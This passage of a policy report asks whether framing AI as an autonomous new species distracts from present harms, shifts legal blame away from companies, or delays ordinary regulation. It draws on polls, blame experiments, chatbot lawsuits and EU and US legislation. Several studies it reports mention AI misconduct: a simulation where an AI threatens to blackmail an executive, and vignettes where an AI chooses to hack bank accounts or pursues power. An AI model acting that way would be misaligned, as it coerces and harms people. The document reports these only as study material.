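Hoes and Gilardi also did not test the species framing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on humanlike descriptions, suggests that such language may contribute to distraction by making speculative minds vivid, but treats this causal role as not yet established.

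The participants were also ordinary citizens, and the same review points out that the experiments do not show what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. Zhu's argument about politicians who prefer one problem at a time could be right even if voters can worry about several.

The experiments nonetheless reinforced a change of mind by Narayanan, who holds the normal technology view and had been one of the better-known supporters of the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year before the paper was published, and he used its publication to say that he had been wrong. He also doubted the version of the argument about advocacy groups, because he had seen AI safety and AI ethics campaigners benefit from each other's work even though they did not want to cooperate.

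### Searches, grants and news stories

Before anyone had run an experiment, people looked for signs of distraction in public data. Grunewald's 2023 analysis, which Swoboda and colleagues relied on, is the fullest early attempt. Grunewald disclosed working in AI governance, closer to the side that worries about existential risk.

Grunewald used Google searches from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in AI existential risk affected interest in other subjects. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, a measure of their usual variation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by an estimated 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3. Grunewald named copyright as the only subject from which existential risk may have drawn interest away, but searches for "AI ethics" also fell slightly, by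 0.1 (95 per cent interval −0.24 to −0.02, which excludes zero). In the raw figures, interest in AI ethics rose by a full standard deviation after existential risk became news, but in the statistical model this rise is explained by growing interest in AI generally. Grunewald conceded that the model probably omitted other influences and called the evidence weak.

Two grants count against a sudden collapse in funding for work on present harms. In August 2023, a few months after the open letter and the statement on extinction, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. It also gave DAIR, Gebru's institute, $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, though, so these decisions may partly predate the letter and statement.

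Grunewald also noted, as a point for the other side, that three of the four roundtables on risk at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing national and international processes were a better place to address harms such as bias. That division of labour is reasonable if those processes then get enough time.

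If attention to AI's risks is finite, competition for it should show most clearly in news coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that described negative effects of AI, published between January 2022 and October 2024. It used a language model to sort the effects into categories, and one article could fall into several. Societal risks, such as job losses and political deception, appeared in 50.6 per cent of the articles, legal and rights-related risks, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, in 32.9 per cent, and existential risks in 7.24 per cent. The model agreed with human coders only moderately well, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap between existential risks and the other two categories is too wide for this to matter much.

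Extinction did not dominate the news in those years. It could still have displaced some reporting, since we can't tell from its share of coverage what editors would otherwise have printed. Differences between outlets hint at some displacement. Outlets with a right-wing bias mentioned existential risks in 9.1 per cent of their articles and environmental risks in 0.7 per cent. For outlets with a left-wing bias, the figures were 6.8 and 2.4 per cent.

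The same researchers examined American outlets more closely in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). Right-biased outlets gave the least coverage to socioeconomic and environmental harms, as a critic might expect, but the most to discrimination and toxic content (36.1 per cent of their articles, against 24.9 per cent for left-biased outlets). The discrimination they covered was often against conservatives, or involved an image generator that portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour. Left-biased outlets wrote about mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. The outlets' political leanings explain this pattern much better than the idea that talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

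Industry news may take more space from coverage of AI's present harms than talk of extinction does. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reports the researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt's argument that journalists foreground extinction and so divert attention from discrimination and energy use. It then cites several studies in which critical voices are far from dominant and the industry seems to lead the coverage. A newspaper that fills its technology pages with product launches has less room for stories about wrongful arrests, whether or not it also covers extinction.

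### After extinction became front-page news

These articles and experiments date from before September 2026, when the subject reached a far larger audience. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's Alignment Science team, backed Coxon and put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent. Axios's *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) called the reaction a panic, and added that Americans had begun to dislike AI long before because of jobs, power bills and data centres.

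This exposed people to far more talk of extinction than five headlines did, and polling followed soon afterwards. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. It also found that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, almost the same share as in March.

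The steady 53 per cent is evidence against distraction, because if talk about extinction distracted people, a month of it should have lowered the figure. The evidence is fairly weak, since new complaints about power bills or layoffs could have offset a fall. The two totals add up to 126 per cent, so at least 26 per cent of respondents must have held both views. If the two views were unrelated, about 39 per cent would hold both (0.73 × 0.53). A true overlap below 39 per cent would mean that people who feared for human survival were less likely than others to expect everyday harm, which is the pattern a critic would look for first.

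Quinnipiac also asked which of two threats worried people more. Even at the height of the alarm, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33 per cent chose autonomous AI agents, the option closer to the idea of a new species.

According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of American liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45 to 44 per cent. Right-biased outlets had been the most likely to write about extinction, so the amount of coverage seems a poor predictor of who worries about it.

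YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) gives little sign that liberals have become calmer about AI's other risks, as they should have if fear of extinction used up people's capacity for other worries about AI. In the September poll, 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 29 per cent of Republicans. But the question covered all kinds of risk, so extinction alone might account for some of the answers.

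Concern about jobs, at least, persisted from August to September. In August, TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life* reported that job replacement was still the main fear. In September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) again found Americans concerned that AI may take jobs, and most wanted to slow its development without stopping it.

Quinnipiac found that 86 per cent of respondents supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Such standards could cover bedtime chatbots or the most powerful models, so the result shows strong support for rules but not which kind people would put first.

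## Whether treating AI as an agent shifts blame from companies

People can start to worry about extinction without worrying less about faulty products. But juries often have to divide fault into shares that add up to 100 per cent, and any share they would like to give a machine must go to somebody else. If describing AI as an independent being crowds out anything, legal responsibility is a likely candidate.

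### How wording could protect a company

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) applies this worry to the wording of laws. Brookings argues that the phrase "AI makes a decision" in a policy obscures the difference between producing an output and choosing to use it. Suppose a program scores loan applicants. People chose its training data, its objective and the cutoff score for refusing a loan, and the bank chose to follow the score. A sentence with the AI as its subject leaves these people out, as Bender and Inie also argued. Brookings adds that technology companies benefit, since responsibility seems less clear when a system "decided" than when a company sold a model whose limits it knew.

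The mechanism may be partly grammatical. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that verbs such as "say" can lead readers to treat the subject as an intentional speaker, although grammar may only strengthen an existing habit. The paper proposes "agentic tool" as a compromise term for a system that pursues goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

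Brookings would reserve "decide" for the human or institutional act that has legal effects, and use verbs such as "score", "rank" and "classify" for software. A rule would name the contractor that runs a face-matching program, the developer that trained it and the threshold for a match, instead of using the phrase "AI verifies identity". This is sensible drafting, but Brookings concedes that many state laws already name who must test, disclose and monitor, and it cites no case in which a company escaped liability because a statute described an AI as deciding.

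The law also gives reason to doubt the claim, because it has always dealt with agents. An employer generally pays for the wrongs that an employee commits at work, even if the employee made the decision alone. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pennsylvania case in which a jury found an employee 19 per cent at fault and the employer 45 per cent. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64 per cent took the employer past the 60 per cent threshold at which it could owe the whole award. If courts extended this doctrine to software, a company would not reduce its liability by calling its chatbot an agent.

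So the claim needs evidence about people rather than grammar, and about whether any shift in blame survives the procedures of a court.

### Humanlike wording and plain wording

Word choice seems to matter little, at least in a single sitting. For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) recruited 900 US residents with no background in computing and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. Each set of articles came in two versions with the same content but different wording. For example, some participants read that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read "the mechanisms behind them" instead. A separate group of 97 read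 alarming articles, including one about a simulation in which an AI model threatened to blackmail an executive.

Participants ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) in six short cases of harm, once before reading and once after. In one case, a restaurant's chatbot gives wrong answers about allergies and a customer has a life-threatening reaction. The table gives both sets of average ranks for the two language-model groups and the group that read the alarming articles.

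| Party | Humanlike wording | Plain wording | Alarming articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1.77 → 1.72 | 1.85 → 1.75 | 1.80 → 1.82 |
| Developer or deployer | 2.06 → 2.09 | 1.97 → 2.01 | 1.96 → 2.01 |
| AI system | 2.17 → 2.19 | 2.18 → 2.25 | 2.24 → 2.17 |

Participants held users most responsible on average and put the AI only slightly below the company. The wording barely changed this. Hou and colleagues measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors:

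BF₀₁ = p(data | no effect) / p(data | some effect)

A factor of 6 means the results are six times as probable if the wording has no effect as they are if it has an effect of roughly the size the researchers thought plausible. By convention, factors above 3 are moderate evidence for no effect, those above 10 are strong evidence, and those between a third and 3 are inconclusive. Across both technologies, the factors were 6.67 for users, 6.36 for developers and 7.32 for the AI.

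The evidence is weaker for language models alone. The factor for developers was 4.91, but those for users (2.64) and the AI (2.82) were inconclusive. The results also depend on the expected size of the effect. Hou and colleagues assumed a typical effect on responsibility of about a quarter of a rank. When they halved that, the factor for developers fell to 2.60, which is also inconclusive. The experiment is therefore decent evidence against a noticeable shift in blame, but it does little to rule out a slight one.

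After reading the alarming articles, participants thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of 147,324 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (36.87). Yet there was moderate evidence that they held developers as responsible as before (3.27 in favour of no change). This is probably the most useful result in the study, because articles about blackmail and loss of control are much closer to a species framing than a textbook sentence with a livelier verb is. The result is based on answers before and after reading, and the two surveys used different cases. But the other groups answered the same two sets of cases, and developers' average rank fell by 0.01 to 0.05 in those groups, compared with 0.05 among people who read the alarming articles.

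A ranking does not measure how much blame each party receives, so someone who came to blame the user, the company and the AI all a little less would give the same ranking as before. The question also combined developers with deployers, and a participant could reasonably have counted the restaurant as either a deployer or a user.

Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (*Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, 2026) came closer to testing the idea of AI as a new kind of being. In four experiments, the researchers described an AI to 2,702 people as autonomous, as sentient (able to feel), as both or as neither. Describing it as autonomous made AI seem more threatening but had no effect on the policies people preferred. Describing it as sentient had inconsistent effects on those preferences. The experiments did not measure blame for a particular injury.

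### When the AI chooses the method

What an AI system does may affect blame more than how writers describe it. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told British and American participants about a fictional user whose AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

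When Brown ordered the AI to break into the accounts, his average blame rating was 86.7 and the AI's was 47.4. When he asked it only to "generate money quickly" and it chose hacking by itself, his rating dropped to 49.7 and the AI's rose to 73.7. In a third version, the AI developed its own aim of gaining power and hacked the bank to pay for it. The ratings barely changed, at 49.4 for Brown and 73.2 for the AI. This version is the closest that Carro and Lagnado came to a species framing, and it shifted no more blame than the version in which an ordinary assistant chose a criminal method.

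These versions left out the company. In a later study, with 159 people in the final sample, Carro and Lagnado added a developer:

| Average blame | Brown orders the hacking | The AI chooses hacking |
|---|---|---|
| User | 87.5 | 36.4 |
| AI system | 49.2 | 68.5 |
| Developer | 77.8 | 82.2 |

The AI's independence moved blame away from the user, as before, but the developer's blame stayed about level (P = .29). The published figures give a rough 95 per cent interval for the change:

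difference = 82.2 − 77.8 ≈ 4.5 (before rounding)

standard error ≈ √(29.3² / 81 + 23.3² / 78) ≈ 4.2

interval ≈ 4.5 ± 8.3 ≈ −4 to +13

A fall of more than about four points on a 100-point scale is therefore unlikely. This is evidence against the concern that talk of autonomous AI leads people to blame developers less.

However, this result is awkward only where the developer has behaved badly, as it had in both versions of the experiment. When Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in testing that the system could suggest attacks on banks, and had released it anyway to beat competitors. When the AI chose hacking, the developer had skipped adequate security tests. A company that tests its product thoroughly and still fails to foresee the harm has a much better excuse, but participants did not judge such a company. The developer was also careless in different ways in the two versions,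 which could have hidden an effect of the AI's autonomy in either direction.

Another of the study's measures gives the defenders less support. Participants also rated how far each party could have foreseen the losses, and the developer's score fell from 80.8 to 61.7 when the AI chose the method. Some of that drop must be because the developer had seen test results in the other version. But negligence generally depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, so a company could benefit in court from its product's apparent independence even if people blamed the company just as much.

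Carro and Lagnado's results also bear on Brookings' drafting advice. When the AI chose hacking, Brown's blame was 49.7 without a developer in the story and 36.4 with one. It was 28.2 when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The comparison is rough because they recruited separate and older participants for these later studies. But it suggests that naming the company, as Brookings recommends, matters, and that more technical detail about the software could make the humans look less responsible, which Brookings would not want.

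Some earlier research supports the critics. In a 2024 study cited by Carro and Lagnado, Minjoo Joo found that people who perceive a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the humans involved less accountable. Carro and Lagnado also cite conflicting results from studies of cars, health care and farming, so the direction of the effect probably depends on the setting.

### Jurors who want to blame the machine

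Participants who rate each party separately can blame both a developer and its AI heavily. Nguyen and colleagues instead had 199 Americans divide 100 per cent of the fault, as jurors do. Each mock juror judged two of four accidental harms: a fake kidnapping with a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. They first split the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself.

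Of the 190 jurors who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Jurors did so most often where the company had helped to cause the harm, in about 40 per cent of judgments on the manuscript and 37 per cent on the deleted data. The figures were 16 per cent for the kidnapping and 10 per cent for the weight-loss plan. One juror reasoned almost exactly as Brookings fears people will, putting 65 per cent of the fault for the deleted data on the AI and declining to blame the company separately because it "wasn't directly involved in the deletion".

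Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the blame again. Their term for what often followed is blame leakage, in which fault first assigned to the AI moves to the victim or the user rather than to the company. The simplest measure of it is:

leakage = a − ΔD

a is the share of blame that the juror first gave the AI, and ΔD is the increase in the company's share once the AI is removed. One juror first gave 10 per cent to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the juror gave 12 per cent to the victim, 47 to the company and 41 to the user. The company's share rose by only 7 points, so 8 of the AI's 15 points leaked to the victim and the user. Leakage occurred in 71 of the 97 judgments that had blamed the AI, or 73 per cent.

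But that juror had only scaled up the remaining shares in proportion, which is how American courts often divide the share of a defendant who cannot pay. Nguyen and colleagues found leakage beyond such rescaling in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27 per cent. Another juror began with the same shares and ended with 25, 30 and 45, so the company's share fell even though the AI's 15 points had to be divided among the remaining parties.

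Both figures may be too high. No group in the experiment divided the fault a second time with the AI still available, so some of the leakage could be people changing their answers because they were asked twice. Real jurors also never get a form with a space for the AI, so they may never assign it a share.

Blaming the AI was at most weakly correlated with seeing AI as humanlike. At the end of the study, Nguyen and colleagues asked jurors how far the AI systems they used every day could plan and control themselves, and how far they could feel pain and pleasure. Blame had a correlation of 0.12 with the planning answers (95 per cent interval −0.02 to 0.25) and 0.11 with the feeling answers (−0.04 to 0.26), where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Two-thirds of participants gave AI the lowest possible score for both pain and pleasure, which left little variation in the feeling answers to correlate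 with blame. It seems that people can blame an AI while still regarding it as a machine, much as they might blame a faulty lift.

### What leakage costs a victim

Suppose an accountant uses an AI agent to tidy her files, and it deletes a client's records, costing the client $100,000. A juror thinks the company behind the agent is 60 per cent at fault, the accountant 20 per cent, the AI 20 per cent and the client not at all. The judge explains that the AI cannot bear fault, so the juror must reassign its 20 per cent to one or more of the others.

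Most American states use some form of comparative negligence, which reduces a victim's compensation by their share of the fault. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia and the District of Columbia largely keep the older rule of contributory negligence, under which a victim who is even slightly at fault gets nothing.

| Where the AI's 20 points go | Client / company / accountant | Comparative negligence | Contributory negligence |
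|---|---|---|---|
| All to the company | 0 / 80 / 20 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 15 to the company, 5 to the client | 5 / 75 / 20 | $95,000 | $0 |
| All to the accountant | 0 / 60 / 40 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

If the juror decides that the client should have kept copies and moves five points of blame to her, she loses $5,000 in most of the country and the entire $100,000 in Maryland. Proportional rescaling can't move a blameless client to partly at fault, because zero multiplied by anything is still zero. The larger of the two leakage figures therefore exaggerates the danger under contributory negligence. In 13 of the 95 judgments, the victim's share of the blame rose by more than rescaling would explain, and that rise would newly bar compensation only if the juror had first found the victim blameless.

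Shifting blame to the accountant can also reduce what the client collects, if the accountant has no money. In a state where each defendant pays only for its own share of the fault, the client would collect $80,000 from the company if the AI's share had been assigned to the company, and $60,000 if it had been assigned to the accountant. Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care, which would let the client collect the full amount from either. The European Union's new product liability rules, which cover AI products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, already allow this where several companies are liable for the same damage. Nguyen and colleagues accept that their rule could burden small developers. The rule also would not help a victim who had been assigned the AI's share of the blame, as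 happened in 23 of the 97 judgments.

One objection to such a rule is that sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay for everyone. In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues explained various liability rules and showed the jurors what each division of fault would cost. Only 10 of 258 judgments crossed a threshold that changed who paid, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard of the threshold. Nine of the ten helped the victim. One juror made what they described as a small adjustment, lowering a victim's share of fault from 50 to 49 per cent, which was just enough to save the compensation.

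### Chatbots in court

No jury has yet had to divide the blame for a death linked to a chatbot. In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a court docket review for the app maker Veisund, Moen (2026) reported that no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. He found one substantive ruling, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*.

Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot on Character.AI, an app for conversations with invented characters. The company asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words as speech. On 20 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined, at that stage, to treat the words as protected speech. She also let Garcia's product liability claims proceed where they concerned defects in the app rather than ideas the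 characters expressed. Garcia had included the chatbots' humanlike manner among those defects, so the quality that supposedly shifts blame away from companies was part of her case against one.

Conway decided only that the claims could go ahead, and other courts need not follow her. Garcia and several other families later settled, and according to Moen, judges dismissed the settled cases in October 2026. Character.AI declared bankruptcy the same month. *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the bankruptcy followed several lawsuits over the deaths of minors and significant revenue struggles. An insolvent company may be unable to pay damages even if a jury blames it.

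Reporters often make the AI the subject of the sentence, but plaintiffs still sue the company. In June 2026, Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* referred to litigation accusing "the artificial intelligence tool" of encouraging self-harm, but the Canadian mother in the story had sued OpenAI. Love's *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says* (2026) reported on parents in North Carolina whose 13-year-old daughter had spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with Google's AI. According to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*, they brought an ordinary product liability case, alleging that Google negligently put a dangerous version of its Gemini model on school laptops. The case is now in a federal court in California. If North Carolina law governs it, contributory negligence could become an issue,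 although courts there presume that a 13-year-old is incapable of it unless the defendant proves otherwise.

Some plaintiffs deliberately describe OpenAI, rather than ChatGPT, as the one acting. When Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new suits accusing OpenAI of negligence, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old, it opened with a parent's complaint that "OpenAI is allowed to talk to children". Florida has also sued OpenAI, and Moen lists further suits by states dated 14 October 2026. These suits came in the same autumn that extinction became front-page news, so the alarm did not stop families or state governments from using ordinary law.

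Air Canada came close to blaming its chatbot in a small Canadian case. The chatbot had misinformed a passenger, Jake Moffatt, about refunds on fares for bereaved travellers, and the airline denied liability for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 a tribunal member said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He ordered Air Canada to pay.

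The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI that August. In its formal answer, the company argued that his death resulted at least partly from his "misuse" of the product. That argument shifts blame to the victim without treating ChatGPT as an agent. Companies have long made the same kind of argument about lawnmowers and ladders, and it is probably a greater threat to injured people than talk of alien minds.

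Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) argues for a statutory duty of care in place of voluntary commitments by chatbot companies. With such a duty, families would at least not have to depend on how each judge classifies software.

### Laws against blaming the AI

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. They may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so companies can no longer use Air Canada's argument there.

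AB 316 is narrower than it sounds, because a defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable and present evidence that someone else was at fault. OpenAI can therefore still make its argument about misuse. Blame leakage can also continue, because the law stops a company from using the AI as an excuse but doesn't shift the AI's share of the blame to the company. The exception for foreseeability may matter more. Without using the word "autonomous", a company's lawyer could cite Jack Clark's description of AI as an unpredictable creature to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. That argument could backfire, since a company that sells something it calls unpredictable has foreseen that it may misbehave.

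Other states have legislated about what an AI system is. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 passed laws that deny legal personhood to AI, along with animals and features of the natural environment. Ohio's House Bill 469, as introduced in September 2025, went further by proposing to declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from marrying, owning property or running a company.

Bans on AI personhood stop a company from avoiding liability by setting up an AI system as a legal person with its own liabilities and no money. But no American state treats AI as a person now, so the bans mostly restate current law. They don't settle who should bear an AI's share of the blame, and the jurors in Nguyen and colleagues' study began to reassign that share when they learned that an AI is not a legal person. A legislature that wants companies to bear it has to assign it to them, much as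 Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions divides fault between developers and deployers in some discrimination cases.

Ohio's bill, which started from the premise that AI is only a tool, did assign responsibility, though not in a way Brookings would welcome. As introduced, it held the owner or user who directed an AI system responsible for harm from that system, and left developers liable mainly for defects in design, construction or instructions. A small firm that rented an AI agent could have been the first held responsible for the agent's mistakes.

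## Why some ordinary AI rules were delayed or dropped

Officials' time is more limited than public concern. If talk of runaway AI were taking up that time, governments would be writing a lot about runaway AI and little about fraud or bias, and ordinary rules would be failing because nobody was working on them.

### What governments write about

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents on AI, including laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers, all last active between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on 24 risks: 1 if the document left the risk out, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly, and 3 if it set out specific measures, usually in a paragraph or more. One document can count towards several risks.

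| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of all 684 | Documents with specific measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security weaknesses in AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 |
| Unsafe racing between developers or states | 251 | 36.7% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 26.9% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and manipulation | 160 | 23.4% | 62 |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16.4% | 48 |
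| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 |
| Environmental harm | 38 | 5.6% | 2 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5.3% | 7 |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The risk closest to a species framing is an AI that pursues its own goals, and it appears in fewer than half as many documents as discrimination does. Dangerous capabilities appear in more documents than discrimination, 123 to 87, but that category includes AI that helps a person build a weapon, so much of it is unrelated to the idea of AI as a new species. The study's appendix swaps the definitions of fraud and weapons, so those two counts could be swapped too. Either way, AI that pursues its own goals would still rank near the bottom.

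These counts measure the number of documents, not the time spent on them, and a failed bill counts as much as a law in force. They also understate ordinary regulation, because the archive that Hung and colleagues used mostly leaves out general laws that don't mention AI, such as the FTC's ban on deceptive practices.

National security appears in 415 of the federal AI documents and finance in only 93, although a panel of experts rated finance extremely vulnerable to 17 of the 24 risks. Banks are already covered by a lot of general law, which may explain some of the gap. But if another topic is crowding finance out of these documents, it is more likely to be defence than the idea of AI as a new species.

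The pattern is similar outside the United States and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills from places that host no frontier developer, among them the European Union, Britain, Japan, Brazil and Kenya. It includes only provisions on general-purpose AI and automatically counts any provision on loss of control, or on help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, as relevant, which tilts the sample towards frontier risks. Even so, 21 of the provisions on assessing risk mention fundamental rights and 11 mention loss of control.

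Schwab and colleagues also found 127 prohibitions, of which 90 forbid a use of AI, 24 forbid a capability and 13 forbid an outcome. About half of the bans on uses are binding, compared with a fifth of the bans on capabilities. Bans are most common where countries could add them to existing criminal or online safety law. Officials who set out to govern the newest models mostly relied on existing regulators, and four in five of the bodies in charge had their mandates before general-purpose AI became an issue.

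In both studies, present harms get more coverage than loss of control. But much of the coverage is thin, and only 22 per cent of provisions in Schwab and colleagues' sample are binding. To find out whether something else displaced ordinary rules, we have to look at the ones that failed.

### Europe's lost liability directive

Suppose a bank's software rejects a woman's mortgage application because it is biased. Without access to the software's inner workings, she will struggle to prove that anyone was at fault or that the fault caused the rejection. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in September 2022, would have helped her in two main ways, according to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). If her claim was plausible, a court could have ordered the defendant to hand over technical documents. If she then proved the other elements of her case, the court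 would have presumed causation unless the defendant rebutted it.

The draft had gaps, including one that might have defeated the mortgage applicant's claim. It appeared to exclude harm from a human decision that merely took advice from an AI system. Dropping the draft still matters, because the EU's new product liability rules, which cover physical injury, property damage and lost data, would help the user of the bedtime chatbot but not the mortgage applicant, whose loss is purely financial.

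On 11 February 2025 the Commission listed the proposed directive for withdrawal. The only reason it gave was "No foreseeable agreement", as quoted in Reed Smith's *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, and it promised to consider another proposal or another approach. It formally withdrew the directive later that year, and no replacement appears to have followed.

The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive on the same day that US Vice President JD Vance attacked European regulation at the Paris AI summit. Datta and Hartmann (2025) connected the two events in *Commission withdraws AI liability directive after Vance attack on regulation*. American pressure may well have contributed, but the proposal was already in trouble. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that in July 2024 the German conservative Axel Voss, who wanted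 to continue with the proposal, was worried about overlap with the new product liability rules. The technology industry had also been pushing for simpler regulation, according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*.

The Commission gave up on one ordinary AI rule the same day that policymakers in Paris turned away from existential risk. This timing is hard to reconcile with the critics' argument, which implies that ordinary rules should have gained ground after that shift.

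### The AI Act's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or scores borrowers. These rules cover particular uses, so they count as ordinary regulation, even though the Act also regulates the largest models. Most of them were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as toys and lifts, by a year to 2 August 2028.

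Officials gave practical reasons. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities made compliance a heavier burden than expected. In its proposal, the European Commission had also warned of slower innovation.

The official standards were late. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the law, and without one it has to guess how much testing is enough. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) recounts that the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for the standards in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and did not publish the first standard until October 2026.

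Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* points out that the duties on general-purpose models were not deferred. This appears to fit the critics' prediction, since the rules for frontier models stayed in force while the rules for loan software were delayed. A more mechanical explanation is that the duties on models had already applied since August 2025, and companies could turn to a code of practice for guidance, although the Commission has not yet requested standards for those duties.

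The Commission's staff may have been too busy with that code to keep up with the rest of the Act. They missed a February 2026 deadline for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, which is some evidence for this, but checking it would require staffing records. The late standards, however, came from outside committees, not from the people drafting the code.

The amending law also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, or images of child abuse. A provider breaks the ban by selling a system meant for that purpose, or one that foreseeably produces such images and lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. Lawmakers probably would not have added it if they had lost sight of present harms.

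Raposo (2026) notes in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the talk around the amendments was about "simplification" and "protecting Europe's competitiveness". She considers the changes more cosmetic than real, but she complains that the duties remain too heavy, not that officials were distracted from them.

### Colorado and the federal override

Colorado passed the first broad state law against discrimination by AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed it in May 2024 but said he worried about the burden on technology companies and a patchwork of state laws. In 2025 the legislature postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the federal Justice Department sided with xAI. The following month Colorado replaced the law with a narrower one, due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The new version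 drops the general duty to take reasonable care against discrimination. It relies more on telling people when software has contributed to a decision against them and giving them a chance to have a human review that decision.

The House of Representatives and President Trump have meanwhile tried to block state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most of these laws, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a federal law to override the state laws. The order said that American companies could not win a race against foreign adversaries under fifty sets of rules, and it singled out Colorado's law for criticism. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and Congress does not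 appear to have passed a general override by December 2026.

A moratorium of this kind would have stopped states from enforcing laws on biased hiring software as well as laws on catastrophic risk. Its supporters wanted less of both kinds of regulation, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the two compete.

### Three explanations

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Reasons officials gave |
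|---|---|---|
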